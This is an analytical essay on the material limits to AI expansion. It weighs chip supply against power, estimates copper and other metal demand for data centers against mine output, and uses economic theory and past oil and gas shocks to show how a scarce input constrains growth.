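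That forecast held up. TSMC's revenue rose by 12% in the second quarter and another 16% in the third, to $46.7 billion. TSMC also reported shipping more wafers in the third quarter, so higher prices alone don't explain that quarter's growth. In April it had warned that more expensive chemicals and gases might reduce its profits, but its gross margin rose from 66.2% to 67.7% in the next quarter. These figures suggest that the crisis disrupted the supply of materials without reducing the output of leading-edge chips, although Manara Magazine describes it as a disruption to the world's supply of semiconductors. A longer closure, or one that cut off Taiwan's gas supply, could have reduced chip output.

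### Whether chips or power run short first

TSMC's leaders think chips are a tighter limit than power. In January 2026 Wei told investors he had asked cloud companies about their power supply. They told him they had started work on it five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck," as Stratechery quotes him. By October TSMC had sent teams to check construction and power supply at American data centers, and Wei described the feedback as good. Even after allowing for power and its customers' finances, the company found more demand than it could meet, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027. Wei couldn't predict whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

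Both TSMC and its customers have reasons to exaggerate. Asian chip shares were falling sharply around the time of the October call, so TSMC had investors to reassure, and a cloud company that admitted it lacked power might lose its place in line for chips. But TSMC is spending over $60 billion a year on the assumption that customers can use what it makes. Memory prices are better evidence because they reflect what buyers actually pay. Companies have little reason to pay five times as much for memory they don't expect to be able to power. Some may be stockpiling, but that would not easily explain three- to five-year contracts.

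Akimitsu, by contrast, argues that electricity is becoming "the layer that decides who can build new data centers." His evidence is the long wait to connect new power plants and the size of the grid queue at its 2023 peak. The queue has since shrunk, and much of it consists of plants that nobody will build. It is also a poor guide to companies that generate their own power. A remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, carries more weight because Microsoft is one of the largest buyers of AI chips. He said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it lacked powered buildings to put them in.

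If AI's power needs roughly doubled to 30 GW in 2025, the chips added that year needed about 15 GW of data center capacity, but Sightline Climate counted only about 6 GW of new capacity. Many chips may have gone into older buildings or sites that Sightline missed, while others may have sat in warehouses, so these figures don't settle the question yet. A reliable count of uninstalled chips would help more than another survey of grid queues.

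On present evidence, chips limit the industry as a whole more than power does in late 2026, and memory is probably the scarcest part. Power still determines which sites open on time, and an individual company can run short of it while the industry is short of chips. Around 2028 or 2029, TSMC's new plants will be producing and the memory shortage may ease, so power could become the tighter limit if turbines and grid connections haven't caught up. The newest chips would keep their value even in a power shortage, because TSMC's next process, due in 2028, should use 25 to 30% less power than its current best at the same speed, and a company that can't get a larger grid connection would pay extra for that.

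## Copper and the other metals used in bulk

Chipmakers use small amounts of rare materials, but data centers and the power lines and plants that serve them use hundreds of thousands of tonnes of ordinary metals. Copper gets the most attention because nearly all electrical equipment contains it and forecasters expect mine output to fall well short of demand in the 2030s.

### How much copper a megawatt needs

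Copper carries current from a data center's transformers to its racks, and copper plates draw heat away from the chips. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that an AI training site uses 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt. The servers contain 2 to 7 tonnes of that, and most of the rest delivers power or removes heat. Chinese AI sites use 47 tonnes because operators there often install twice the power equipment they need, in case some of it fails. Cryptocurrency miners accept outages and install no backup, so their sites use 21 tonnes.

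Other published figures vary widely. The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric gives 20 to 40 tonnes per megawatt, according to Australian Mining Review's *The global copper crunch*. Analysts at the bank Macquarie estimated 4.2 tonnes, which S&P Global (2024) reported was between a tenth and a fifth of the estimates from J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence. Macquarie attributed its low figure to fiber-optic cable replacing copper for moving data. But the 2026 study puts the expected saving from that switch at only 4 to 5 tonnes per megawatt, too little to explain most of the difference. Macquarie's total is close to the 2026 figure for servers alone, which suggests it left out much of the power and cooling equipment.

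Copper use per megawatt will probably fall. *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect*, a Reuters column by Home, describes NVIDIA's plan to supply racks at 800 volts, which would let a wire of the same thickness carry 157% more power. NVIDIA sells the equipment and so has a reason to promote it, but delivering the same power at a higher voltage does take less current, and therefore less copper.

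The power plants and transmission lines that serve data centers add to the total. S&P Global expects them to use 1.0 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040, when it forecasts 36 GW of new data center capacity. That is about 28 tonnes per megawatt of new capacity, half for transmission lines and half for wind and solar plants. A site that burns gas in its own generators would avoid much of this copper use.

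A simple formula turns these figures into yearly demand:

copper per year = gigawatts built × 1,000 × tonnes per megawatt

The table assumes that the world builds 20 GW of AI capacity a year, about the rate at which the IEA expects AI servers to ship in 2030. It compares the copper needed each year with annual mine output of 23 million tonnes.

| Copper per megawatt | Copper for 20 GW | Share of mine output |
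|---|---|---|
| 4.2 tonnes (Macquarie) | 0.08 million tonnes | 0.4% |
| 20 tonnes (low end, Schneider Electric) | 0.40 million tonnes | 1.7% |
| 39 tonnes (AI training site) | 0.78 million tonnes | 3.4% |
| 47 tonnes (Chinese AI site) | 0.94 million tonnes | 4.1% |
| 67 tonnes (AI training site, lines and power plants) | 1.34 million tonnes | 5.8% |

Annual copper demand depends as much on the pace of construction as on the copper in each megawatt. For AI to reach 327 GW by 2030, RAND's high figure, companies would have to add about 124 GW in the last year. At 67 tonnes of copper per megawatt, that would take 8.3 million tonnes, more than a third of what the world mines in a year. Copper would be a serious constraint at that pace, though the industry would first need enough chips and generators to build so much.

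AI companies could outbid most other buyers of copper. At mid-2026 prices of about $13,500 a tonne, the 39,000 tonnes in a one-gigawatt site would cost around $530 million, or 2% of the $24 billion that Epoch AI estimates for chips and buildings. If the price doubled, the site would cost 2% more. Utilities are more exposed to copper prices, because copper makes up 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

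### Aluminum, steel, silver and battery metals

Data centers use 60 to 70 tonnes of minerals of all kinds per megawatt, according to a World Economic Forum figure that Home cites. Subtracting 39 tonnes of copper leaves at most about 30 tonnes for everything else. Even if all of that were aluminum, 20 GW would use 0.6 million tonnes, less than 1% of the roughly 70 million tonnes the world smelts each year. Steel is even less likely to run short. At 500 tonnes per megawatt, a deliberately high guess, 20 GW would need 10 million tonnes, about 0.5% of world production.

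The amount of silver and batteries a data center needs depends on how it gets its power. Solar panels contain roughly 10 tonnes of silver per gigawatt. If every new AI site ran off-grid, with 3.6 GW of panels for each gigawatt of data center, 20 GW of sites would need about 720 tonnes of silver, close to 3% of annual mine production.

Giving 20 GW of data centers four hours of battery storage would take 80 gigawatt-hours, about 5% of the 1,500 gigawatt-hours of batteries that the world bought in 2025. Storing enough solar power to run them through a 16-hour night would take about 21%. That would be a large new demand, but battery makers have been expanding quickly. The IEA reports that battery demand grew by more than 35% in 2025. Lithium output has also kept up with decades of growth. USGS puts it at 290,000 tonnes in 2025, while countries other than the United States produced 6,100 tonnes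 in 1994.

### Electric cars, grids and the forecast shortage

Data centers account for a small part of the growth in copper demand. S&P Global forecasts that total use will rise by half between 2025 and 2040.

| Use of copper | 2025, million tonnes | 2040, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, appliances, machinery and other traditional uses | 18 | 23 |
| Electric vehicles, grids, renewables and storage | 9 | 16 |
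| of which electric vehicles | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Data centers and their power supply | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Defense | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 28 | 42 |

Electric vehicles alone add more than twice as much copper demand as data centers. The study projects a supply shortfall of 10 million tonnes in 2040 unless companies invest in more mines. According to its press release, *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens as the Race for AI* (2026), traditional uses and the energy transition would by themselves cause a shortfall of more than 7 million tonnes. The release also puts the extra demand from AI and defense together at 4 million tonnes, about twice the increase in the study's own figures.

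The sponsors of the study include the mining companies BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan, the commodity trader Trafigura, and Google. Miners gain when governments fear a shortage and approve mines faster. Two other sponsors, Northern Dynasty and Resolution Copper, have spent years seeking approval for disputed mines in the United States. S&P Global says it alone is responsible for the conclusions, and it publishes many of its assumptions, but its forecast is at the high end of the range of forecasts.

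The IEA expects copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040 under current policies, half the growth in the industry-funded forecast. It still projects that existing and planned mines will supply 25% less than the world's need for mined copper in 2035. The IEA doesn't sell copper, but its member governments, many of which depend on imports, set it up to warn them about insecure supplies.

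The gap in each forecast is best understood as a measure of how much supply and demand have to change, not as the amount of copper buyers will go without. Higher prices will bring about part of that change by leading some buyers to use less and some mines to produce more. The IEA had projected a 30% gap a year earlier, and cut it as new projects advanced in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia.

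### From discovery to production

An average copper mine opens 17 years after the deposit is discovered, based on 214 mines that S&P Global examined. Exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits take about 12 of those years. The company then takes 2.6 years to decide to build, and construction takes another 2.3. The process has slowed, from 13 years for mines that opened in the late 2000s to 18 for those that opened in the early 2020s.

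A deposit that geologists discover in 2026 will therefore not supply AI companies with copper before the 2040s. But more copper can reach the market in less than 17 years, because companies already know of many undeveloped deposits. Expansions of existing mines make up 48% of the new supply in the study's list of projects. A company that has its permits could open a new mine in about five years.

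Politics can make the wait much longer. A United Nations survey found the Cobre Panama deposit in 1968, and the mine opened in 2019 after its owner invested billions of dollars. In 2023 Panama's Supreme Court ruled the mine's contract unconstitutional, and the owner stopped production.

Over the next few years, accidents at existing mines will affect copper supply more than new discoveries will. A mudflow at Grasberg in Indonesia, flooding at Kamoa-Kakula in the Congo and other disruptions reduced world copper output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, according to *Acid test* (2026), an article on the trade site Mining.com. That is more copper than data centers and their power supply used that year.

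The closure of the Strait of Hormuz then cut off much of the world's traded sulfur, which chemical plants turn into sulfuric acid. More than 15% of newly mined copper comes from operations that dissolve the metal out of ore with acid, and some had only 30 to 60 days of supplies left. China worsened the shortage by banning acid exports from May 2026. The copper price, which had averaged $9,500 in 2025, passed $14,000 that month.

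### Poorer ore and growing reserves

Miners usually dig the richest ore first. Ore from South American mines contained 1.3 tonnes of copper per 100 tonnes in 2000, but only 0.7 tonnes in 2024. Producing one tonne of copper took about 77 tonnes of ore in 2000 and 143 tonnes in 2024, before allowing for metal lost in processing. Mines worldwide also remove about 1.8 tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore. At that rate, producing a tonne of copper in 2024 meant moving around 400 tonnes of ore and waste rock.

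Trucks have to haul all this rock, and mills have to grind the ore to powder. Energy use per tonne of copper therefore rises, though more slowly than the amount of ore mined per tonne. Between 2003 and 2013, Chile's copper mines increased their output by 30% and their energy use by 46%, or 12% more energy per tonne. Larger trucks, better mills and sensors that sort out waste rock early can offset part of the effect of falling ore grades. Whether they could keep doing so in a fully automated economy is a much longer-run question.

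World copper reserves have more than tripled since 1970 even as ore grades have fallen, so falling grades don't prove that copper is running out. Both trends are partly due to higher prices, which make poorer ore worth mining. In 2024, mining and processing a tonne of ore cost an average of $30.20. At a copper price of $9,500 a tonne, ore has to contain at least 0.32% copper to cover that cost, ignoring construction costs and processing losses. At $13,500, 0.22% is enough. Rock between those two grades is waste at the lower price but can count as reserves at the higher one, which makes reserves larger and lowers their average grade.

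Mining companies also keep finding more copper around the mines they already have. Since 2005 they have added 400 million tonnes to known reserves and resources this way, according to S&P Global. Chile's Collahuasi mine alone added 73 million, more than three years of world output.

This is good evidence that the world won't run out of copper in the next few decades, but weaker evidence that copper will stay cheap. Geologists discovered deposits containing 389 million tonnes in the 2000s and only 120 million in the 2010s. The 2010s figure will probably grow as companies drill further, but exploration budgets are half what they were in 2012.

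### Recycling and aluminum

More than 450 million tonnes of copper are in use in buildings, cables, vehicles and machines. Most of it will stay there for decades, so the supply of scrap depends mainly on what people built long ago. S&P Global estimates that discarded products will contain 15.7 million tonnes of copper in 2040, up from 8.4 million in 2025. Its forecast of a 10-million-tonne shortage already assumes that the share recyclers recover will rise from 50% to 66%. Recovering all the discarded copper would close only about half of that gap.

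Aluminum conducts about 60% as well as copper, so an aluminum wire has to be thicker to carry the same current. But aluminum is so light that half a tonne of it can replace a tonne of copper. Most overhead transmission lines already use it. Manufacturers prefer copper inside crowded AI racks because thicker cables would block cooling air and because copper conducts heat better.

The study concludes that users have already made most of the feasible substitutions. Its sponsors would like that to be true, and the conclusion fits poorly with NVIDIA's plan to deliver more power through less copper. Aluminum could also replace more of the copper in ordinary buildings, vehicles and air conditioners, where customers are sensitive to price, and that would leave more copper for data centers.

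Switching from copper to aluminum would have drawbacks. Smelting a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so replacing a million tonnes of copper with half as much aluminum by weight would use around 7 terawatt-hours. The war with Iran also disrupted smelters in the Middle East, which produces about 8% of the world's aluminum.

### The dispute over Simon Michaux's estimate

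In 2021 Simon Michaux, a researcher at the Geological Survey of Finland, calculated what it would take to replace the entire fossil fuel system with electric vehicles, renewable power, hydrogen and batteries. *Wake up, but for what* (2023) quotes him as concluding that reported world mineral reserves were too small for even one generation of the batteries needed for vehicles and power storage. If he is right, AI adds to the demand for metals that are already too scarce for the energy transition.

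Most of the demand in Michaux's calculation came from batteries. According to Ahmed in *Debating the transition*, Michaux assumed that the world would need about a month of battery storage to get through periods with little wind or sun. The world generates roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, so four weeks of storage would be about 2,300 TWh, more than 1,500 times the capacity of the batteries sold in 2025. Twelve hours of storage would be one fifty-sixth of that amount. Few planners would use batteries to store a month of electricity, because transmission lines, reservoirs, extra wind and solar farms and a few backup plants can cover long gaps at far lower cost.

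The same dispute came up again in 2025, when the geologist Lawrence Cathles published a study of copper that assumed five days of battery storage. CleanTechnica, a site that campaigns for clean energy, objected in *Electrification Won't Crash on Copper* (2025) that he had overlooked pumped water storage and more flexible electricity use.

Carbon Tracker, a think tank that favors a fast energy transition, replied to Michaux that he had also assumed the wrong kind of battery. The batteries in his estimate relied heavily on nickel and cobalt, while manufacturers were already moving to lithium iron phosphate, which contains neither. The IEA has since lowered its forecast for cobalt demand because of this switch. But the argument doesn't work for copper, because lithium iron phosphate batteries contain on average 73% more copper than nickel-based ones.

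Carbon Tracker also pointed out that the minerals for clean energy would weigh about 300 times less than the fossil fuels they replace. That figure compares refined metal with fuel and leaves out the hundreds of tonnes of rock moved for each tonne of copper. A fair comparison would count that rock and the rock that coal miners move, which would make the advantage much smaller.

Michaux's central conclusion fails because he treats reserves as a fixed stock and assumes an extreme amount of storage. His warning about the speed of mining is stronger. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy (2023) found that many energy models leave out how long mines take to build and how fast production can grow. Such a model can show a country installing solar farms and power lines on schedule even though the metal for them would arrive years late. Carbon Tracker was right about batteries and the size of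 the resource, but it also accepted that supply bottlenecks are real.

### Has anyone added AI to the energy transition?

In January 2026 S&P Global added AI's demand for copper to that of the energy transition, though critics of AI's growth sometimes claim that nobody has done this for minerals. Its single forecast covers data centers, electric vehicles, grids, renewables and traditional uses. It leaves data centers' share of new power lines out of the energy transition total to avoid counting it twice. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) had already estimated data centers' mineral needs and noted that they overlap heavily with those of clean energy. According to The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, the IEA forecast that data centers would use 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030.

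The second estimate for data centers is much higher, at 1.8 million tonnes in 2030, partly because it includes power lines and power plants and allows for more backup equipment. Its range for 2040 is 1.7 to 2.7 million tonnes. Under either estimate, AI worsens an existing shortage.

A narrower version of the criticism is fair, because these forecasts assume moderate growth in AI and cover the energy transition that analysts expect, not a complete replacement of fossil fuels. If AI reached RAND's 327 GW, the shortage would arrive a decade sooner, with total copper demand in 2030 of nearly 40 million tonnes against a forecast supply of about 33 million from mines and recycling.

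The forecasts also leave out most of what AI might lead people to build. A humanoid robot contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper. If a billion robots were at work by 2040, manufacturers would need about 1.6 million tonnes of copper that year, more than all data centers used in 2025. Ten billion robots, the highest public forecast in the study, would take 16.5 million tonnes, over half the copper the world uses today.

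## How a scarce input limits an economy: theory and past shocks

AI companies can pay more for electricity and copper because both are small parts of their costs. Economists similarly argue that a whole economy can absorb a higher price for an input that is a small part of its costs. This argument works well for small shortages but can fail badly for large ones.

### Hulten's theorem and large shortages

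In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for economies with efficient markets. A small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales:

change in output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × change in its productivity

For an imported input such as oil, the ratio is the country's spending on it as a share of GDP. If energy spending is 5% of GDP, losing 1% of the energy supply lowers output by 0.05%.

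The rule follows from how firms buy inputs. In a competitive market, they buy energy until one more unit adds output worth exactly its price, so losing a unit costs the economy that price. Firms then use more of other inputs, but they were already using those in the best proportions, so a small adjustment gains them almost nothing. How hard the lost input is to replace therefore doesn't affect the result.

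Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity production with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem gives the same loss of GDP if either shrinks by the same percentage. This is hard to believe for large reductions, because if half of Walmart's stores closed, customers could go to other shops, whereas nobody could quickly replace half the electricity supply.

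The theorem is accurate for small changes but underestimates the loss when an input becomes much scarcer. As the input's price rises, each further unit lost reduces output by more than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi approximate the total loss by using the average of the input's share of GDP before and after the shock. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while oil production fell 13% below its trend. Multiplying 13% by the original share gives a loss of 0.23% of world output, while multiplying it by the average share, 4.7%, gives 0.61%.

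The multiplier is more reliable than the estimated loss, because nobody observes the size of the shock directly. Baqaee and Farhi's 2017 draft of the same title estimated the loss at 0.7% of world GDP before the correction and 2.4% after it.

Slow price adjustment can make a shortage more damaging. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models firms that can't change their prices right away, so some lose money and default when a supplier fails. A shortage in one sector can then reduce GDP by more than that sector's share of it. In the model, prices adjust in the medium run, and Hulten's theorem holds again in the long run.

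### A worked example

The standard way to describe partial substitution is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × E^r + (1 − a) × X^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, E is energy and X is all other inputs combined, each measured as a multiple of today's level. Energy's share of costs today is a, and the elasticity of substitution is σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = E^a × X^(1 − a).

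Suppose energy is 5% of costs and automation multiplies every other input by ten, but energy supply only doubles. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The sum in brackets is 0.05 ÷ 2 + 0.95 ÷ 10 = 0.12, and output is 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8.3 times today's level.

| Elasticity | Output, as a multiple of today's | Energy's new share of costs | Ceiling on output if energy stays doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
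| 1 | 9.2 | 5% | None |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 21% | 40 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 97% | 4.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 2 |

Lowering the elasticity from 1 to 0.5 reduces output by only a tenth, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces output by half. At 0.2, the economy has reached 99% of its ceiling, so another tenfold increase in everything except energy would add almost nothing. Two people who agree about energy supply can therefore reach very different conclusions about growth if one assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and the other assumes 0.2.

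Energy's 5% share today is also a poor guide to its importance after such a boom. At an elasticity of 0.2, the price of energy relative to other goods would rise about 40-fold, and almost all income would go to energy's owners. Forecasters can therefore treat a steep rise in energy's share of spending while other inputs expand as a warning that the elasticity is low and output is near its ceiling.

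Something like this has happened slowly in American industry since the Second World War, as industries with slow productivity growth took a rising share of spending. This effect is known as Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that US productivity rose by 68% between 1948 and 2014, and that it would have risen by 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 share of spending.

### How easily economies replace energy

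Short-run estimates of the elasticity of substitution are low. In their model of yearly shocks, Baqaee and Farhi use an elasticity of 0.9 between the products of different industries that consumers buy. They use 0.5 between a firm's own labor and the inputs it buys from others, and published estimates of that elasticity range from nearly zero to 0.8. They use 0.001 between one purchased input and another, so a factory in their model that lacks one component can hardly make up for it with more of the others.

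John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson reached a similar result for energy in a 2021 study of American data. They found almost no substitution between energy and the combination of capital and labor from one year to the next. But after oil prices rose in the 1970s, companies began to develop energy-saving technology much faster than before. Over decades, new technology provided much of the energy saving that companies could not achieve through substitution in a single year.

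Even so, the long-run elasticity may be below one. David Stern and Astrid Kander estimated it at around 0.65 from two centuries of Swedish data. At that value, the economy in the worked example would grow about 8.8-fold, and its ceiling would be over 500 times today's output. Applying a two-century average to an AI boom is risky because the boom might take only a few years, which is too little time to replace most equipment.

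Adjusting to a scarce input takes time because existing machines are inflexible. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) gives the example of a gas-fired glass furnace. Its owner probably can't convert it to oil overnight but may well manage it in several months. Similarly, the chips in a finished data center need a fixed amount of electricity, but the company can choose more efficient ones when it replaces them.

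Whole economies also adapt more easily than individual factories. If gas becomes expensive, a company that uses a lot of it may shrink while one that uses little expands, and customers may import the product instead. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that firms that cannot substitute one input for another can add up to an economy with an elasticity of substitution of one. So even if some plants cannot run without gas, national output need not fall in proportion to the gas supply.

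### Growth on a finite stock of fuel

The worked example limits how much energy arrives each year. In 1974, several economists studied an economy that instead burns a fixed stock of fuel, and worked out the conditions under which its output could still last forever.

Robert Solow considered an economy with a constant population, no technical progress and a Cobb–Douglas production function. He found that it could keep consumption constant forever if capital's share of income was larger than the fuel's share. The economy would have to add the same amount of capital each year and use a little less fuel. To keep output steady, fuel use would have to fall in proportion to

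capital^(−capital's share ÷ fuel's share)

If capital's share is 30% and the fuel's is 5%, the exponent is −6, so each doubling of capital cuts fuel use by a factor of 64. Fuel use never reaches zero, but it falls fast enough that total use over all time is finite. If the fuel's share were larger than capital's, total use would be infinite, and no finite stock could supply it.

Joseph Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population. In his model, consumption per person can last if the yearly rate of technical progress is at least the fuel's share multiplied by the rate of population growth. If the fuel's share is 5% and the population grows by 1% a year, progress of 0.05% a year is enough.

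Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal showed that the economy can do without the fuel altogether if the elasticity is above one, but that output per unit of fuel has a ceiling if it is below one. In the worked example, that ceiling is 20 times today's level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.1 times at 0.2, so fuel that would last 100 years at today's rate of use could support today's output for at most 2,000 years in the first case and about 210 in the second. Without technical progress, output eventually falls to zero in both cases. Dasgupta and Heal therefore also studied an economy that expects a substitute for the fuel to arrive but doesn't know when.

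These results are conditional. Solow showed that an economy would survive if it could cut its fuel use 64-fold by doubling its machines, but not that a real economy can do this. The mathematics also applies mainly to fossil fuels, which people can burn only once. Solar power has a limited yearly supply, but using it today doesn't reduce the supply tomorrow.

### The thermodynamic objection

The Romanian-American economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought this kind of substitution was physically impossible. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), he described production as turning concentrated energy and materials into waste heat and scattered matter. Machines direct that process, but they can't replace the energy and materials, and building more machines uses more of both. He later called the Solow and Stiglitz result a conjuring trick. His former student Herman Daly compared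 it to baking a cake with only a cook and a kitchen.

The objection rules out Cobb–Douglas as a description of the very long run. Heating, lifting or smelting something takes a minimum of energy that no amount of capital can reduce, so the elasticity of substitution for physical tasks must eventually fall below one. Stiglitz more or less accepted this in a 1997 reply, saying that the models were meant for the next 50 to 60 years. Over that period most machines are still far from their physical minimum, and the objection doesn't quantify how much more efficient they can become. It also applies less to growth in services, whose value can rise without a matching rise in energy use.

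Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr tried to measure how much energy contributes to economic growth. They used "useful work," the energy an economy uses multiplied by the efficiency with which its machines convert it into motion, heat or light. In 2005 they reported that capital, labor and useful work together could explain almost all US growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s. Standard models that use only capital and labor leave much of this growth unexplained, and economists attribute the remainder to technical progress.

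If Ayres and Warr are right, 1% more useful work raises output by far more than energy's cost share of around 5% implies. Hulten's theorem would then be wrong even for small changes. The extra output would also be worth several times what the energy cost, so firms would buy more energy until the advantage was gone. Defenders of the finding answer that a firm can't simply feed more energy into the machines it has. That is true in any one year, but it is a weak explanation for a gap that lasts a century, since firms can buy different machines.

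The correlation could have other causes. Growth also raises energy use, because richer people buy more heating, travel and appliances. And useful work includes the efficiency of machines by definition, so a better engine raises it. Part of what looks like the effect of energy is therefore the technical progress that standard models leave unexplained.

Economists have tried to determine whether energy use drives output or the reverse with Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another. Warr and Ayres found in 2010 that useful work helped to predict US output. In 2014, Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern reviewed the large literature of such tests. They could not find a genuine effect across the studies as a whole after allowing for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The one solid pattern was that output helped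 to predict energy use in studies that took account of energy prices.

Stern and Kander's study of Sweden offers the most convincing compromise. While energy was scarce, especially before 1950, using more of it was a major cause of Swedish growth. Once energy was plentiful, technology that made workers more productive mattered more. An elasticity of substitution below one would produce this pattern, and would also make energy important again if AI made everything else abundant.

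### Jevons, *The Limits to Growth* and a bet on metals

Long-run forecasts of scarcity have usually gone wrong by defining the scarce input too narrowly. In *The Coal Question* (1865), Jevons calculated that if British coal use kept growing by 3.5% a year, it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2.6 billion in 1961. Total use by 1970 would be about 103 billion tons, more than the 84 billion that a leading geologist thought miners could reach. Jevons expected deeper mines to raise the price of coal until Britain's growth stopped. He did not expect the coal to run out suddenly.

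British coal output peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and was below 200 million by 1961, less than a tenth of what Jevons had projected. He was right that coal use could not keep growing at 3.5% a year, and Britain did lose its industrial lead. But he had dismissed petroleum as a serious replacement. The elasticity of substitution between coal and other fuels turned out to be high, even though the elasticity between energy and everything else is low. The same distinction applies to AI. If engines can replace large gas turbines, a shortage of turbines matters much less than a shortage of every kind of power.

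The main results of *The Limits to Growth* (1972) came from a computer model called World3. In its standard run, industrial output peaked early in the 21st century and then collapsed as resources became harder to extract, and population fell some decades later. The book is better known for figures that are mistaken for forecasts. One table showed that known copper reserves would last 21 years if consumption kept growing at the rate of the time, and 48 years if reserves were five times larger. Both periods have passed, but the table only illustrated exponential growth.

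In 2008, Graham Turner compared the standard run with 30 years of data and found a close match. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with four versions of the model, and two of them fitted the data best. One assumed twice the original resources and ended in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumed very rapid technical progress and ended in a much milder decline.

A good fit up to 2020 is weak evidence for a collapse afterward, because the scenarios barely differ before then. Almost any model in which population, output and pollution kept rising would have fit about as well. William Nordhaus criticized the model on a more basic point: it had no proper role for prices, so scarcity in it did not lead people to save resources or invent replacements, as it did after 1973. Whether the model is right about the coming decades remains an open question.

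The economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich turned the argument into a bet. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth of each of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

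The timing of the bet favored Simon, because metal prices were high in 1980 and a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of such ten-year bets over the previous century. He would also have won a bet on copper alone that began in 2016, when a tonne cost under $5,000. Price changes over a single decade mostly reflect the mining cycle. Even a win for Ehrlich would not have shown that metals limit growth, because an economy that spends very little on tungsten can pay much more for it.

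### Oil in the 1970s

The oil shocks were much closer to a real test, because politics and war caused the shortage. The exporters' group OPEC restricted supply from 1973, and the price rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974. New restrictions, the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran raised the price to $37 in 1980. US GDP fell by 2.5% after the first shock, and German GDP fell by 0.9% in 1975, according to figures that Moll and colleagues collected.

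Recessions of that size are larger than Baqaee and Farhi's estimate of 0.61% of world output, even though it covers both shocks. Oil probably caused part of the difference. Drivers who paid more for petrol had less to spend on other things. Sales of new cars fell sharply, and people who lost their jobs as a result also spent less. But central banks changed interest rates around the same time, and economists still disagree about how much of the damage that caused.

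Some governments made the shortage worse. The United States controlled oil prices for most of the decade, so drivers queued for fuel and had less reason to save it. The production functions above don't account for such queues, because they assume that a scarce input goes to whoever can make the best use of it.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia. In March 2022, before the shock, a group of economists that included Moll and Schularick estimated that an immediate cutoff would leave output in the first year 1 to 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Studies for trade unions and business associations predicted a loss of 6 to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF suggested that a cutoff would destroy the entire economy.

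The two sides disagreed mainly about substitution. Gas was about 1% of national spending. At that share, a 20% cut in gas lowers output in the production function above by 20% if the elasticity of substitution is zero, by 2.7% if it is 0.05 and by 0.2% if it is one. A very small ability to substitute therefore removes most of the loss. Doubling the share of gas to 2% raises the loss at an elasticity of 0.05 from 2.7% to 4.5%.

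Russia reduced gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra gas from other countries replaced most of the lost gas, and consumption fell by 20%.

| | Predicted loss of output | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moll, Schularick and coauthors, March 2022 | 1–3% | GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated |
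| Union and business studies | 6–12% | The same |

The predictions compare output with what Germany would have produced if it still had Russian gas, which can't be observed, so the two columns measure slightly different things. A 12% loss can still be ruled out, because it would mean that Germany would otherwise have grown by around 12%. A loss of 1 to 3% is plausible, though it is hard to separate from the effects of higher interest rates and weak exports.

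Moll and colleagues are judging a forecast that two of them helped make, so their data should be checked separately. Gas rose from about 1% of national spending to 4% at its peak. For a 20% cut in gas use and an average share of 2.5%, Baqaee and Farhi's method gives an output loss of about 0.5%. In the production function, if a 20% cut quadruples gas's share, the elasticity of substitution is about 0.14. With an elasticity of 0.05, gas would have taken over 40% of all spending. The estimate is rough because prices also reflected fear and a rush to fill storage tanks, and many households had contracts that delayed the increase. But it supports the forecast that output would fall much less than gas use.

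Industry cut its gas use by 26%. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper fell by almost 20%, while production in the rest of industry declined only slightly. Companies imported the products that took the most gas to make. BASF, for example, reduced ammonia production in Germany and replaced it with supplies from its plants abroad and from other producers. These imports helped prevent the wider damage that critics had expected to spread from glass to bottles to medicines.

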